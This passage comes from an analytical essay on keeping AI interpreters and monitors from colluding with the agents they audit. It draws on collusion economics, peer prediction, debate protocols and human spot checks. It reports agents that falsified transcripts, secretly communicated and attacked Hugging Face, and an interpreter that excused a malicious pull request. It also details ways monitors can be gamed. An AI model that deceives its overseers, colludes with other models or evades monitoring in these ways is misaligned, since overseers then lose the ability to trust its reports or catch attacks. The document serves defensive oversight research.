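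The principal can lower the reward by sometimes having an honest second auditor repeat the work. If this happens 20% of the time, and a supervisor who hid proof then pays a penalty of 150, the expected penalty is 30. The bribe of 50 is then worth only 20 to the supervisor, so a reward of 20 is enough. The reward could be lower still if the re-audit also takes the 100 back from the agent. An agent who expects to keep the gain only 80% of the time would pay at most 80, of which 40 reaches the supervisor. After subtracting the expected penalty of 30, a reward of 10 is enough.

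By contrast, Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, point out that harsher penalties for the agent make collusion more expensive to prevent, because they raise the bribe the agent may offer. If the agent in the example also faced a fine of 60, it would pay up to 160 to hide the proof, and the reward without re-audits would rise from 50 to 80. Similarly, if a developer deletes any agent that an interpreter reports, an agent that cares about deletion might have more reason to get the interpreter to collude.

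### Honest outsiders and corruptible insiders

Kofman and Lawarrée also compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who are expensive but never collude. They find that calling in external auditors at random can be the best arrangement. In the example, suppose the internal supervisor finds proof in 30 of every 100 jobs. Rewards of 50 each cost 1,500 in total. If an external auditor re-audits 20% of the other 70 jobs, the rewards fall to 20 each, or 600 in total, but the principal must also pay for 14 external audits. This saves the principal money if each external audit costs less than about 64.

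People are the obvious external auditors in an oversight chain, but their time is expensive and the principal often can't tell whether an auditor is honest. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, note that preventing collusion then means also rewarding honest auditors, who would have refused the bribe anyway. If only one supervisor in ten would take a bribe, the principal in the example could pay 1,500 in rewards, or pay none and lose about 300 to bribery. The 300 values each hidden problem at D, which measures the agent's gain rather than the principal's loss. Paying the rewards becomes the better choice if each hidden problem costs the principal more than 500. An overseer could easily lose far more from a hidden attack on another company than the agent gained by carrying it out.

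The re-audit also needs an honest second auditor. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) models two auditors who might both take bribes. Sending the second auditor only some of the time fails to stop collusion if the principal always or never tells the auditors which of them came first. It works if the principal sometimes tells the second auditor that it is second, and the agent doesn't know when this has happened. A second auditor who knows that the first took a bribe can earn a reward by exposing it, and so demands a larger bribe than the agent, who has already paid the first auditor, can profitably offer.

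Sending both auditors at once is simpler. The agent has 100 to spend, so it can offer each of them 50 (for simplicity, with k = 1). The principal promises 60 to an auditor who reports the proof while the other hides it, and fines the other 60. Each auditor then gets:

| | Other auditor reports | Other auditor hides |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 0 | 60 |
| Hides | −10 | 50 |

Each auditor does better by reporting, whatever the other does. If both report, neither earns a reward, so the principal pays only their ordinary wages. Kofman and Lawarrée add that the auditors must not be able to communicate, and that collusion becomes more likely if they play the game repeatedly.

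This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and copies of a model may not play it as strangers would. Suppose both copies are hiding the proof, and one estimates that if it reports, the other will too with probability *b*. Reporting then yields 0 with probability *b* and 60 otherwise, while hiding yields 50, so hiding is at least as good once *b* reaches one sixth. A larger reward raises this threshold, but Kofman and Lawarrée cap the reward at the agent's gain of 100, because above that the agent and an auditor could profit by arranging an exposure and sharing the money. Even at 100, the threshold is only one half. Most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated once the stated similarity was high enough, so an overseer shouldn't count on two copies to expose each other.

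### Incentives the other side can't see

Collusion can fail when each party knows something the other doesn't, because whoever offers a bribe has to guess how much the other would accept. *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Laffont, 1997) analyses this case. *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 2000) extends the analysis to parties whose private information is related, as an interpreter's and an audited model's often would be. In that case, the principal can get the most efficient result by checking one report against the other, but only if the parties can't collude.

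*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2018) examines whether a principal could create this kind of ignorance on purpose. For example, a crime might be worth 50 to an agent, who would lose 100 if the supervisor reported it. The principal detects a false report 20% of the time and then dismisses the supervisor. If every supervisor earns 250, each expects to lose 50 by lying, so a bribe that covered this loss would use up the agent's whole profit from the crime.

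Now suppose the principal pays half the supervisors 250 and the other half nothing, and the agent can't tell which kind it faces. A tiny bribe works on the unpaid half, but the others report the crime, so the agent gains 50 half the time and loses 100 the other half. A bribe of just over 50 works on everyone but again uses up the profit. Neither offer makes the crime worthwhile, and the average wage has fallen from 250 to 125. With the formula Ortner and Chassang derive for the best spread of wages, the average falls to about 77.

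Ortner and Chassang compare secretly varying supervisors' wages to Operation Ampscam, in which New York police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who can't tell the officers from ordinary inspectors has to risk arrest or offer everyone a bribe large enough to tempt the most reluctant. Paying people different wages for the same work may seem unfair, so Ortner and Chassang suggest varying how closely the principal checks each supervisor instead, which places very little burden on honest supervisors. In an oversight chain, this would mean checking some interpreters' reports much more often than others and hiding the pattern from the audited models.

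Hidden variation can also backfire, because supervisors already differ in how much they dislike taking bribes. Suppose this reluctance is worth between 0 and 100 to each supervisor, and most are near the top, so that the share below *x* is (*x*/100)². If every supervisor loses 30 on average by lying, a bribe of 80 persuades those whose reluctance is below 50, or 25% of them. If half of them lose 10 and the other half lose 50, the same bribe persuades 49% of the first group and 9% of the second, or 29% overall. If most supervisors were near the bottom of the range, variation would help. Nobody knows whether a corresponding range exists for language models, or what it looks like.

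A new policy may lead agents to commit fewer crimes while supervisors report more of them, or the reverse, so the number of reports can't show whether the policy has worked. Ortner and Chassang cite a study from India, where a larger role for women in local government led to more reports of crimes against women but fewer actual crimes. Similarly, if interpreters start raising fewer alarms, an overseer can't conclude that the agents are behaving better.

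Comparing supervisors at a single point in time is more informative. Some supervisors are checked by the principal more often than others. If they also report more crime, and agents can't tell which supervisors they are, then a small shift towards frequent checks should reduce crime. This inference assumes that the extra reports are true.

### Paying for accusations

The reward of 50 in the first example assumed hard evidence. If evidence is soft, meaning a supervisor can claim proof without having any, the same reward encourages false accusations. Suppose half of 100 agents have low costs and the supervisor finds proof against 30 of them. A dishonest supervisor can claim proof against the other 70 too. The 20 with low costs will accept 200, and the supervisor collects 50 for each of them. The 50 with high costs will refuse to work at a loss, so the principal loses half its output in addition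 to paying for the accusations.

Baliga shows that the principal can fix this by also asking the agent, who knows what the supervisor found. The two report at the same time. If both report proof of low costs, the agent gets 200 and the supervisor 50. If both report no proof, the agent gets 300 and the supervisor nothing. If they disagree, neither gets anything. The supervisor therefore earns nothing from a false accusation as long as the agent tells the truth. If they collude to hide proof, the agent has to give up its whole gain of 100 to make up for the supervisor's lost 50.

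Honest reporting is stable under this scheme, but so is an outcome where the supervisor and agent always report no proof. A supervisor who expects the agent to report no proof whatever happens gains nothing by producing proof, since the two reports would disagree. Two models that both tend to find nothing wrong could settle into this outcome without a bribe. Peer prediction, which scores reports against one another, has the same weakness.

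Two parties working together can forge some evidence that one couldn't forge alone. *Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) gives the example of a drunk driver's blood test. A police officer can ignore the sample but can't create a false one alone. With the driver's help, the officer can easily substitute a clean one.

A transcript has the same weakness, because the audited model writes most of it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident altered some of their transcripts without an interpreter's help. A server log that the two models can't change, even by cooperating, is a better basis for rewards. Kessler (2004), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, found that more frequent audits don't help the principal if colluders can only hide evidence, but that more frequent audits and more accurate ones both help if colluders can falsify it.

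Khalil and colleagues conclude that a principal should always prevent extortion, in which a supervisor threatens a damaging false report, but may do better to allow some bribery when evidence is soft. Extortion punishes agents who behaved well, while a bribe at least costs the wrongdoer something. The argument against extortion applies quite well to AI, because if a developer retrains every agent that an interpreter accuses, false accusations will train well-behaved agents to change. The argument for tolerating bribery applies poorly, since a bribe does nothing for the people harmed by an unreported attack.

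A developer could easily recreate the false-accusation problem in training. An interpreter that gets a reward of 50 for each correct alarm and no penalty for a false one does best by raising an alarm about everything. If a false alarm instead carries a penalty of F, and the interpreter assigns probability *p* to a real problem, raising an alarm increases its expected reward only when 50*p* is greater than F(1 − *p*). With F = 10, *p* has to exceed one sixth, and with F = 50 it has to exceed one half. The developer can choose F by weighing the harm from a missed problem against the time people waste on a false alarm, but someone still has to find out which alarms were false.

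### What counts as a payoff for a model?

People work for wages they expect to receive, but a language model in ordinary use generally receives nothing for writing a report. The closest equivalent is the score in reinforcement learning, where training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Average scores therefore matter in some of the same ways as expected wages, even if we assume nothing about what the model wants. If hiding problems scores higher on average than reporting them, training will tend to produce an interpreter that hides problems.

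The comparison with people fails for rare penalties. A penalty of 150 that applies 20% of the time and a penalty of 1,500 that applies 2% of the time both average 30 per offense, so a person who had read the rules might treat them alike. Training, however, responds to the penalties that actually occur. An interpreter that hid evidence 100 times would have a 13% chance of never receiving the rarer penalty, in which case every episode would have reinforced hiding. With the more frequent penalty, that chance is practically zero. Developers should therefore prefer frequent, moderate penalties in training, even though economists often treat a large fine as a cheap substitute for frequent inspection.

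After training ends, the auditor keeps the behavior it learned, even though its reports are no longer scored. The developer can still catch a false report by re-auditing and use it in the next round of training, but that prospect won't deter an auditor that doesn't care about consequences.

A model that does care about consequences creates a different difficulty, because the overseer doesn't know D. In the example, D was the difference between two known costs, but nobody can look up how much a model with a hidden aim would value a successful deception. If that value is 10,000 instead of 100, the reward has to be 5,000 instead of 50. The model also might not value the score at all, and might report honestly only while it suspects that someone is scoring it.

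### Deals between models

The economic theories assume conditions that make collusion easier. Ortner and Chassang assume that a supervisor who accepts a bribe always keeps the bargain, for instance by destroying the evidence in front of the agent. An AI agent often finishes its work before an interpreter reads the transcript, so it can't see whether the interpreter kept a promise. It also usually has no money or other resources to offer. For two unrelated models in that position, k may be close to zero, so even a small reward for honest reporting could be enough to make the interpreter report.

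Two models that audit each other can collude by repaying leniency with leniency. If they keep memories between jobs, each can also punish the other for breaking a deal. An overseer can remove much of this opportunity by running audits in only one direction and starting each job with a fresh copy. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated even though they were supposed to work alone, so a developer shouldn't assume that closing the intended channels will prevent negotiation.

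Collusion can also take place before the supervisor has found any evidence to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, model an agent who pays the supervisor not to monitor. The supervisor then never finds the evidence, so it has no need to lie about it. They show that the principal can ignore such deals if monitoring takes few resources and is likely to produce information. Reading a transcript of millions of tokens may take a lot of compute and be unlikely to produce information. An interpreter that skims the important parts can write a report in which every sentence is true, so a penalty for false statements wouldn't apply.

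Copies of one model may be able to collude without a deal. If the interpreter values the audited model's success as its own, it gains D directly when it hides a problem, and no value is lost in a payment between them. The reward in the first example therefore has to rise from 50 to 100, or from 20 to 70 with the random re-audits. Secret incentives also lose much of their effect, because they work by disrupting negotiations that copies don't need. Economists usually assume that the parties have separate interests and need a payment to align them, and this is the assumption hardest to justify for copies.

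### Keeping the scores apart

A developer can accidentally give an agent and its interpreter an incentive to collude. Suppose it trains them together and gives each one point whenever the overseer accepts the agent's work. If the interpreter reports a flaw, both get nothing, but if it hides the flaw and the work is accepted, both get a point. If the overseer catches one in five hidden flaws and withholds the point, the interpreter's penalty for being caught has to exceed 4 points before hiding a flaw is worse for it, on average, than reporting it. If the interpreter's score doesn't depend on acceptance, it gains nothing by hiding a flaw, so any penalty for hiding one favours reporting.

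The interpreter and the audited model should therefore not share a training score. The interpreter's score should depend on how well its reports match evidence that neither model controls, not on how well the audited model performs or how many accusations the interpreter makes. The two halves of an NLA can still share a score because both belong to the interpreter, although this creates other problems.

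The interpreter's score can also become linked to the audited model's in less obvious ways. A developer might try several interpreters and keep the one that delays the fewest releases, which selects for leniency even if training never rewarded it. Or the developer might train the audited model to win the interpreter's approval, which rewards it for learning what persuades that interpreter. An interpreter that shares the audited model's weights can't be fully separated from it, even if it is scored separately.

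Giving the two models separate scores removes one cause of collusion but not others. Models trained separately can still have similar aims or habits. If Sol's charitable account of the malicious pull request came from such a habit, a theory about bribes does little to explain it. Training could still correct the habit if the people scoring the reports noticed it, but it would reward the charitable account if they missed it too or had a related model do the scoring.

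Incentives work only if someone finds out, at least some of the time, whether a report was true. A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, showed that incentives can change how people report, but in that setting an inspector can return to a factory and measure its emissions again. An overseer can similarly check a claim that an agent contacted a certain server. For a claim about what the agent intended, there may be nothing to measure, and then the overseer has no sound basis for rewarding or penalizing the auditor.

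## Does questioning interpreters separately expose a coordinated lie?

An overseer who can't check a report directly may still catch a false one, because liars can contradict each other. Police question suspects in separate rooms for this reason. Two suspects may have rehearsed an alibi, but a detective can ask about details they never discussed, such as who sat nearer the window. In the 1980s, computer scientists proved that this kind of questioning can expose a false claim however well the liars have prepared. The proof covers only claims of a certain form, though, and most of what interpreters report doesn't have that form.

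### Two provers in separate rooms

*Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) describes a system in which two "provers" with unlimited computing power try to convince a checker with limited computing power that a claim is true. The provers can agree on any strategy beforehand and share a list of random numbers. Once the questions start, they cannot communicate or see each other's questions. The checker must accept a true claim from honest provers more than two-thirds of the time, and must accept a false claim at most a third of the time, whatever strategy the provers use.

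In a small example, four points are each joined by a line to the other three. The provers claim to have coloured every point red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. This is false, because four points that are all joined need four colours. In each round, the checker independently picks a random point for each prover and asks for that point's colour. The two answers must match if both provers got the same point, and differ otherwise.

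There are 16 equally likely pairs of questions. The provers' best plan is to memorise one colouring in which only two points share a colour. The checker then catches them when it asks each prover about a different one of those two points, which happens in 2 of the 16 cases. Giving different colours for the same point doesn't help, because the checker would catch them when it asked both about that point, and at least one other pair of questions would still expose them.

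The checker therefore catches the lie in each round with probability at least 1/8, so the lie survives *n* rounds with probability at most (7/8)ⁿ. That upper bound is 26% after 10 rounds, 7% after 20 and about 0.1% after 50. If the provers could hear each other's questions, they would name different colours for different points and the same colour for the same point, and the checker would never catch them.

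Ben-Or and colleagues' protocol uses separation differently. The first prover gives the checker a disguised bit, 0 or 1, and the second later supplies the number that removes the disguise. Because the second prover has never seen the disguised value, it can pass off the wrong bit at most half the time. Twenty repetitions cut that chance to about one in a million.

These methods work because the checker has information besides the provers' answers. In the colouring example, it knows which points are joined, and no set of false answers fits all of those lines. If it had to ask the provers about the lines too, they could describe a different drawing that can be coloured with three colours and answer consistently about that one. An overseer who hasn't read the transcript is in much the same position. Two interpreters that both describe an attack as routine maintenance can keep giving matching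 answers, however many questions the overseer asks.

Random questions can also miss a small lie. Suppose a drawing has 1,000 lines and the provers' colouring breaks the rule on only one. A checker who asks about the two ends of a random line in each round needs about 3,000 rounds for a 95% chance of catching the lie. One false sentence in a long report would be similarly hard to catch.

The method therefore suits claims that the overseer can tie to something it already has, such as claims about what a given program outputs. It is much less useful for claims about why an agent wrote the program.

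### Scoring reports against each other

Peer prediction is meant for cases where the overseer knows nothing about the item. It scores a report by comparing it with someone else's report. Paying for simple agreement would fail, because two interpreters could always answer "safe". Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, analyse a score that removes this temptation:

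score = agreement on the same item − agreement on unrelated items

Each agreement counts as 1 and each disagreement as 0, and the reporters don't know which items the overseer will use for which part.

Suppose two honest interpreters label transcripts "safe" or "unsafe". Both answer "safe" on 40% of transcripts and "unsafe" on 30%, so they agree on the same transcript 70% of the time. Each answers "safe" 55% of the time, so on two unrelated transcripts they agree by chance 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time. The average score is the difference, 0.70 − 0.505 = 0.195. If both always answered "safe", they would always agree on both the same and unrelated transcripts, and the score would be 1 − 1 = 0.

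But this score, like an NLA's reconstruction score, wouldn't change if both interpreters swapped "safe" and "unsafe". Shnayder and colleagues consider such swaps unlikely in practice because they require coordination and bring no extra reward. That assumption is reasonable for strangers, but less so for models that may have developed a private code in training.

A coordinated answer can also score higher than an honest one. Suppose the interpreters ignore what the agent did and answer "safe" whenever the agent's own description of the work contains the word "routine", which half of the descriptions do. They agree on every shared transcript and on half of the unrelated ones, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than twice the honest score. Their answers track a real feature of the transcripts, but that feature is the agent's wording rather than its actions.

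Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this problem is general. For any scoring rule that uses only the reports and requires no prior knowledge of how the reporters' information is distributed, there are situations in which everyone scores higher by coordinating on an easily judged but irrelevant feature than by reporting honestly. In their main example, students grading one another's essays can save effort by judging length or formatting.

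Gao and colleagues also show that occasional checks by a trusted reader can work better without peer prediction than with it. To extend the example, suppose careful reading lowers an interpreter's score by 0.02 points, perhaps because its developer penalises long reasoning. On some transcripts, the overseer scores the interpreter against a trusted reader who is as accurate as an honest interpreter. Honest labelling scores 0.195 there, and labelling by the word "routine" scores nothing. If the interpreters get a fixed score on all other transcripts, honest reading is worthwhile once the trusted reader covers about 10% of transcripts. If they get the peer prediction score on the others, coordinating on "routine" gives them a higher net score until the trusted reader covers 65%. Gao and colleagues found the same ordering for every applicable peer prediction rule that they knew of.

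On a graded scale, such as the 1-to-5 scale Sol used to rate transcript entries, two raters can also raise their score by treating neighbouring grades as one. Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 assessments from online courses and found that the condition that rules out such merging held for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Their revised score gives credit for any pair of grades that tend to occur together. This removes the gain from merging, but raters can still gain by tracking the wrong feature.

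Peer prediction has nevertheless worked well on language models when the model doing the scoring is much smaller than those it scores. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted it to free text by having a small model estimate how probable one participant's answer is, before and after seeing another's. An answer scores well if it makes the other participants' answers easier to predict. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then trained it again using this score. The second training restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the scoring model had only 0.135 billion parameters. Asking a small model to judge answers directly gave results worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times larger.

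This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use a weak, trusted model to check a strong one, but it isn't evidence about collusion. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover a participant who deceives alone, and that collusion needs more research. The theorems also assume that each participant has a single private answer to each question, which leaves out the irrelevant second signal that causes the problem in Gao's argument.

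### Setting models against each other

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate, which is meant to prevent cooperation by giving two models opposite goals. One defends an answer, the other attacks it, and a person decides who wins. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain the original theorem and try to repair its main weakness.

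In the original version, the debaters keep splitting a disputed claim into smaller ones. If a computation of 1,024 steps contains an error, the attacker can say which half it is in, then which quarter, and so on. After ten splits, only one step remains for a person to check. A dispute over a pull request might narrow to which version of a software library a company is running. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with little computing power can settle far more complex questions this way than it could alone, if both debaters have unlimited computing power.

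Real debaters can't work everything out, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime but doesn't find its factors. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains an actual factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't work out which, so it loses. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it also arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

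In prover-estimator debate, one model (the prover) splits a claim into smaller ones, and the other (the estimator) gives the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then picks one of those claims and marks its probability as too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, and a person judges the last one. The prover gains only when it is right about the direction of an error, and in proportion to the error's size. Before the last step, an error means the estimator's probabilities at one level don't fit those it gave at the level above.

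Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again one level down, the error falls to at most 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw it can't find itself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can hold a dishonest prover to a low average score without needing vastly more computing power than the prover. But the computing power it needs grows steeply with the number of claims at each split. For *q* claims, the bound includes the factor *q* × 2³*ᑫ*, which is 128 for two claims and about 10.7 billion for ten, so each split can contain only a few claims.

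The guarantee for an honest prover needs stronger assumptions, namely that the prover can answer every smaller claim and that the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each smaller answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the conclusion that most studies support it has a stability of 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all be right has a stability of 100, because a 1% chance of error at each step could mean that exactly one step fails every time.

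With *d* levels of splitting, an honest prover can guarantee an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1). With three levels, that minimum is 1/256 for the drug argument but only 1 in 100 million for the chain. Many arguments about code are closer to the chain, so the protocol may reject arguments that are correct but fragile, which is safer than accepting incorrect ones. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the earlier definition of stability that affected the main theorem.

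Both forms of debate assume that one model's gain is the other's loss, so two debaters can't both raise their scores by making a deal. But if both models want the code accepted for some reason other than the debate score, the one reviewing it can lose on purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a related concern that debaters can argue honestly and within the rules while still disclosing information in the transcript that they shouldn't.

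### Are varied systems hard to unite?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued more broadly that designers can prevent AI systems, even superintelligent ones, from colluding. Drexler repeated the argument in 2022 and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, interact repeatedly and know the same things about their situation. It is harder among many systems that have different histories, opposing roles, few channels between them and only one decision to make at a time, and hardest when a single defector can ruin the deception.

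Drexler adds that developers have ordinary reasons to build systems this way. They get better answers by having several models propose solutions and others look for flaws, and they get more stable results by using a fixed model on each problem separately.

Adding critics who decide independently can greatly reduce the chance that all of them go along with a deception. If each has a 90% chance of going along, five critics all do so 59% of the time and twenty do so 12% of the time. Adding copies that all make the same choice does not reduce that chance.

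Critics reply that highly capable systems would look for a way to cooperate if all of them stood to gain. They might predict one another's choices and cooperate with whichever systems they expected to do the same. A less capable designer can't list every way they could do this. Drexler's claim is more modest than this reply suggests, since it requires only that some arrangements prevent collusion. Neither side has a proof, but the objection is more persuasive for systems far more capable than their designers than for present models.

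A more practical problem for current models is that they may be too similar for Drexler's conditions to hold. Using models from several developers doesn't guarantee variety, because the best ones already share many errors. Models can also coordinate without messages. Aharon and colleagues asked models to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, and told them to pick the option most unlike the others. Two answers chosen at random matched 99% of the time, and almost every answer was Ontario, the only option outside the United States. People asked to pick without that hint matched 24% of the time. The models matched only 57% of the time when the question also told them to coordinate.

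Some of these habits are easy to disrupt. The models often said they picked the first option because another language model would probably do the same. An overseer can defeat this strategy by giving each interpreter the options in a different random order. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), which tests coordination between isolated copies, uses a similar safeguard. Each pair of words appears twice with the right answer reversed, so a model that merely prefers one word or position succeeds once and fails once. Shuffling does not stop interpreters from agreeing on a choice like Ontario, which stands out wherever it is on the list.

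### When the interpreters are copies

Questioning suspects separately can expose a rehearsed lie because people usually improvise differently, but copies of the same model may improvise alike. Suppose an overseer asks two lying interpreters ten questions about the same episode that they couldn't have prepared for. If each pair of invented answers matches 20% of the time, they have about one chance in ten million of avoiding a contradiction. If the answers match 80% of the time, the chance is 11%, and at 99% it is 90%. Two honest interpreters that each get 5% of details wrong, independently, would contradict each other at least once in about 64% of such interviews. Liars that improvise alike could therefore look more reliable than honest interpreters.

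Multi-prover proofs keep their full guarantee when the provers are copies of each other, because the theorem already allows provers to share any plan and any random numbers, and shared training can't give them more than that. Ben-Or and colleagues note that, for deciding whether a claim is true, a single source with no memory can replace the separate provers if each question includes the earlier conversation with the prover it is meant for. An overseer could therefore question one model in separate conversations. A third or fourth prover doesn't extend the range of claims the method can prove, and the method still works only for claims the overseer can tie to known facts.

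Using copies of the same model as interpreters undermines peer prediction more than the other methods. The copies respond to the same superficial features in the same way, so they can earn the higher score for a wrong answer without coordinating. Training them on that score could strengthen this tendency.

Debate between copies of the same model may still work during training, since the score rewards whichever copy wins. It is less dependable after training, when the models are no longer updated on the result. A copy that values the other's success could then concede, and the theorems about the debate game wouldn't apply.

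Drexler's argument doesn't cover a panel of copies, because similarity is one of the conditions that make collusion easy. But the advice to limit the systems' shared knowledge can still help. Two copies that read the same transcript can invent the same false story from it. If one reads the transcript and the other reads only a server log that the agent couldn't alter, a story invented from the transcript will often conflict with the log. The overseer should ask for specifics, such as how many servers the agent contacted in a given hour, because both copies could answer a vague question with "nothing unusual". Specific questions still fail if both copies apply the same rule to different evidence, for instance by leaving out every Hugging Face server. To catch that, the overseer needs some questions whose answers it already knows.

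## How much can human spot checks establish?

The most direct way to answer a question about a transcript correctly is to have a person read it. But people have time to read only a small fraction of the transcripts, so an overseer needs to know how much a few careful readings can establish about the rest.

### How many transcripts to read

Suppose a share *p* of a large set of transcripts has some fault, such as an attack that the interpreter described as routine work. A transcript picked at random is free of the fault with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one bad case is therefore

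1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3/*p*. The table also gives the reading time for transcripts of a million tokens, assuming each takes fifty hours to read and a reader works 2,000 hours a year.

| Share of bad transcripts | Random checks needed | Reading time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 42 | 1 year |
| 1% | 299 | 7 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 75 years |

The formula assumes that the set is much larger than the sample. In a set of 1,300 transcripts, a fault that affects 0.1% of them appears in only one, and a person would have to read 1,235 transcripts for a 95% chance of opening that one.

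By the same rule, if *n* random checks turn up no faults, the true share of faults is probably below 3/*n*. For *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts, METR told some agents to misbehave and then used a model to edit mentions of those instructions out of the agents' written reasoning. People checked 100 runs and found no incorrect edits. If those runs were a random sample, up to 3% of the edits could still be wrong, or about 130 of the 4,426 runs with written reasoning. That much uncertainty is fine for a research dataset, but an overseer couldn't accept it when checking for attacks.

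Small samples are more useful for measuring common things than rare ones. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that traced back to one organising agent. The 95% interval is wide, at roughly 15% to 50%, but it is enough to show that this agent had substantial influence.

### Who draws the sample, and from what

This arithmetic doesn't hold if the interpreter chooses what people read. If 91 of 1,300 transcripts are bad, an interpreter that is hiding them can hand over 42 clean ones every time. An interpreter that is only too lenient could have a similar effect by rating the bad transcripts as unimportant. In the Hugging Face case, Sol had usually picked out the passages that people read. After the interpreter has submitted its reports, the overseer should draw a random sample that includes transcripts the interpreter called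 safe. Someone other than the interpreter should also compile the list of transcripts, because a transcript missing from the list can't be sampled.

People should then read the transcripts themselves. Someone who checked only Sol's summary of the malicious pull request for errors would have found a coherent account of some diagnostics. But transcripts can also be false. The agents in that incident worked out how to run one command while their transcript showed another, which is one more reason to check transcripts against server logs.

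Agents that expect a check may also put their effort into passing it. These agents tried to falsify their transcripts because they believed the automatic scorer would read them for signs of cheating, a check that OpenAI had apparently never built. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) analyses the problem with a mathematical model. In the model, rare random checks deter every type of agent when the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't learn beforehand what the overseer will check, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward. If agents can erase the evidence easily enough, no amount of checking deters all of them.

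In the same model, stricter checking leads the agents that still misbehave to hide it better, so the share of them that get caught can fall. This is another reason why a fall in detected misconduct does not prove that behaviour has improved.

### Rechecking auditors in Gujarat

The pollution trial in Gujarat provides some of the best evidence on how random rechecks affect human auditors. Factories there had to submit a yearly audit, but each chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

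The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups and left one under the old system. In the other, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings also earned more.

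Near the end of the trial, the engineers took readings at factories under the old system too, without telling the auditors or affecting their pay. The auditors had reported only 7% of readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, as above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. 73% of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. A regulator who saw only the audit reports would have thought nearly every factory was complying.

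Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's work under the two systems, so it didn't come from hiring more honest people. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly at the dirtiest factories, probably because those factories expected the regulator to receive accurate reports.

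False reporting continued under the new system. Auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers. It is also unclear how much the rechecks contributed, because the researchers introduced them together with the other changes. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, and that rechecks alone would have been weak if a factory could still hire a more lenient auditor. By the same reasoning, spot checks on an interpreter may achieve little if the developer can still replace a strict interpreter with a lenient one.

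The drop in pollution is the result least likely to carry over to AI, since it depended on factory owners anticipating a penalty. The engineers' checks in the comparison group carry over best, because measuring how far reports are from the truth works whatever the auditor's motives are.

### Auditing every road in Java

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested a much higher rate of checking in an experiment across 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of such projects, but Olken told a random group of villages that auditors would certainly come, and they did.

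To measure theft separately from the audits, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated how much material the builders had used. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with the amount each village said it had spent. Some material is always lost during construction, so Olken had several test roads built without corruption and adjusted the measure to show nothing missing on those.

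In an Indonesian experiment, making an audit certain reduced missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by the poverty research network J-PAL. The reduction is more impressive because, as J-PAL notes, many people considered the audit agency corrupt.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that knew an audit was coming. The auditors examined the accounts and inspected the roads, but most of their findings were about procedure, and few could have proved theft. Project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, which may have replaced some of the stealing. Checking every case is therefore not enough if the checkers can't establish what happened. People who can no longer get away with one kind of misconduct may also switch to another.

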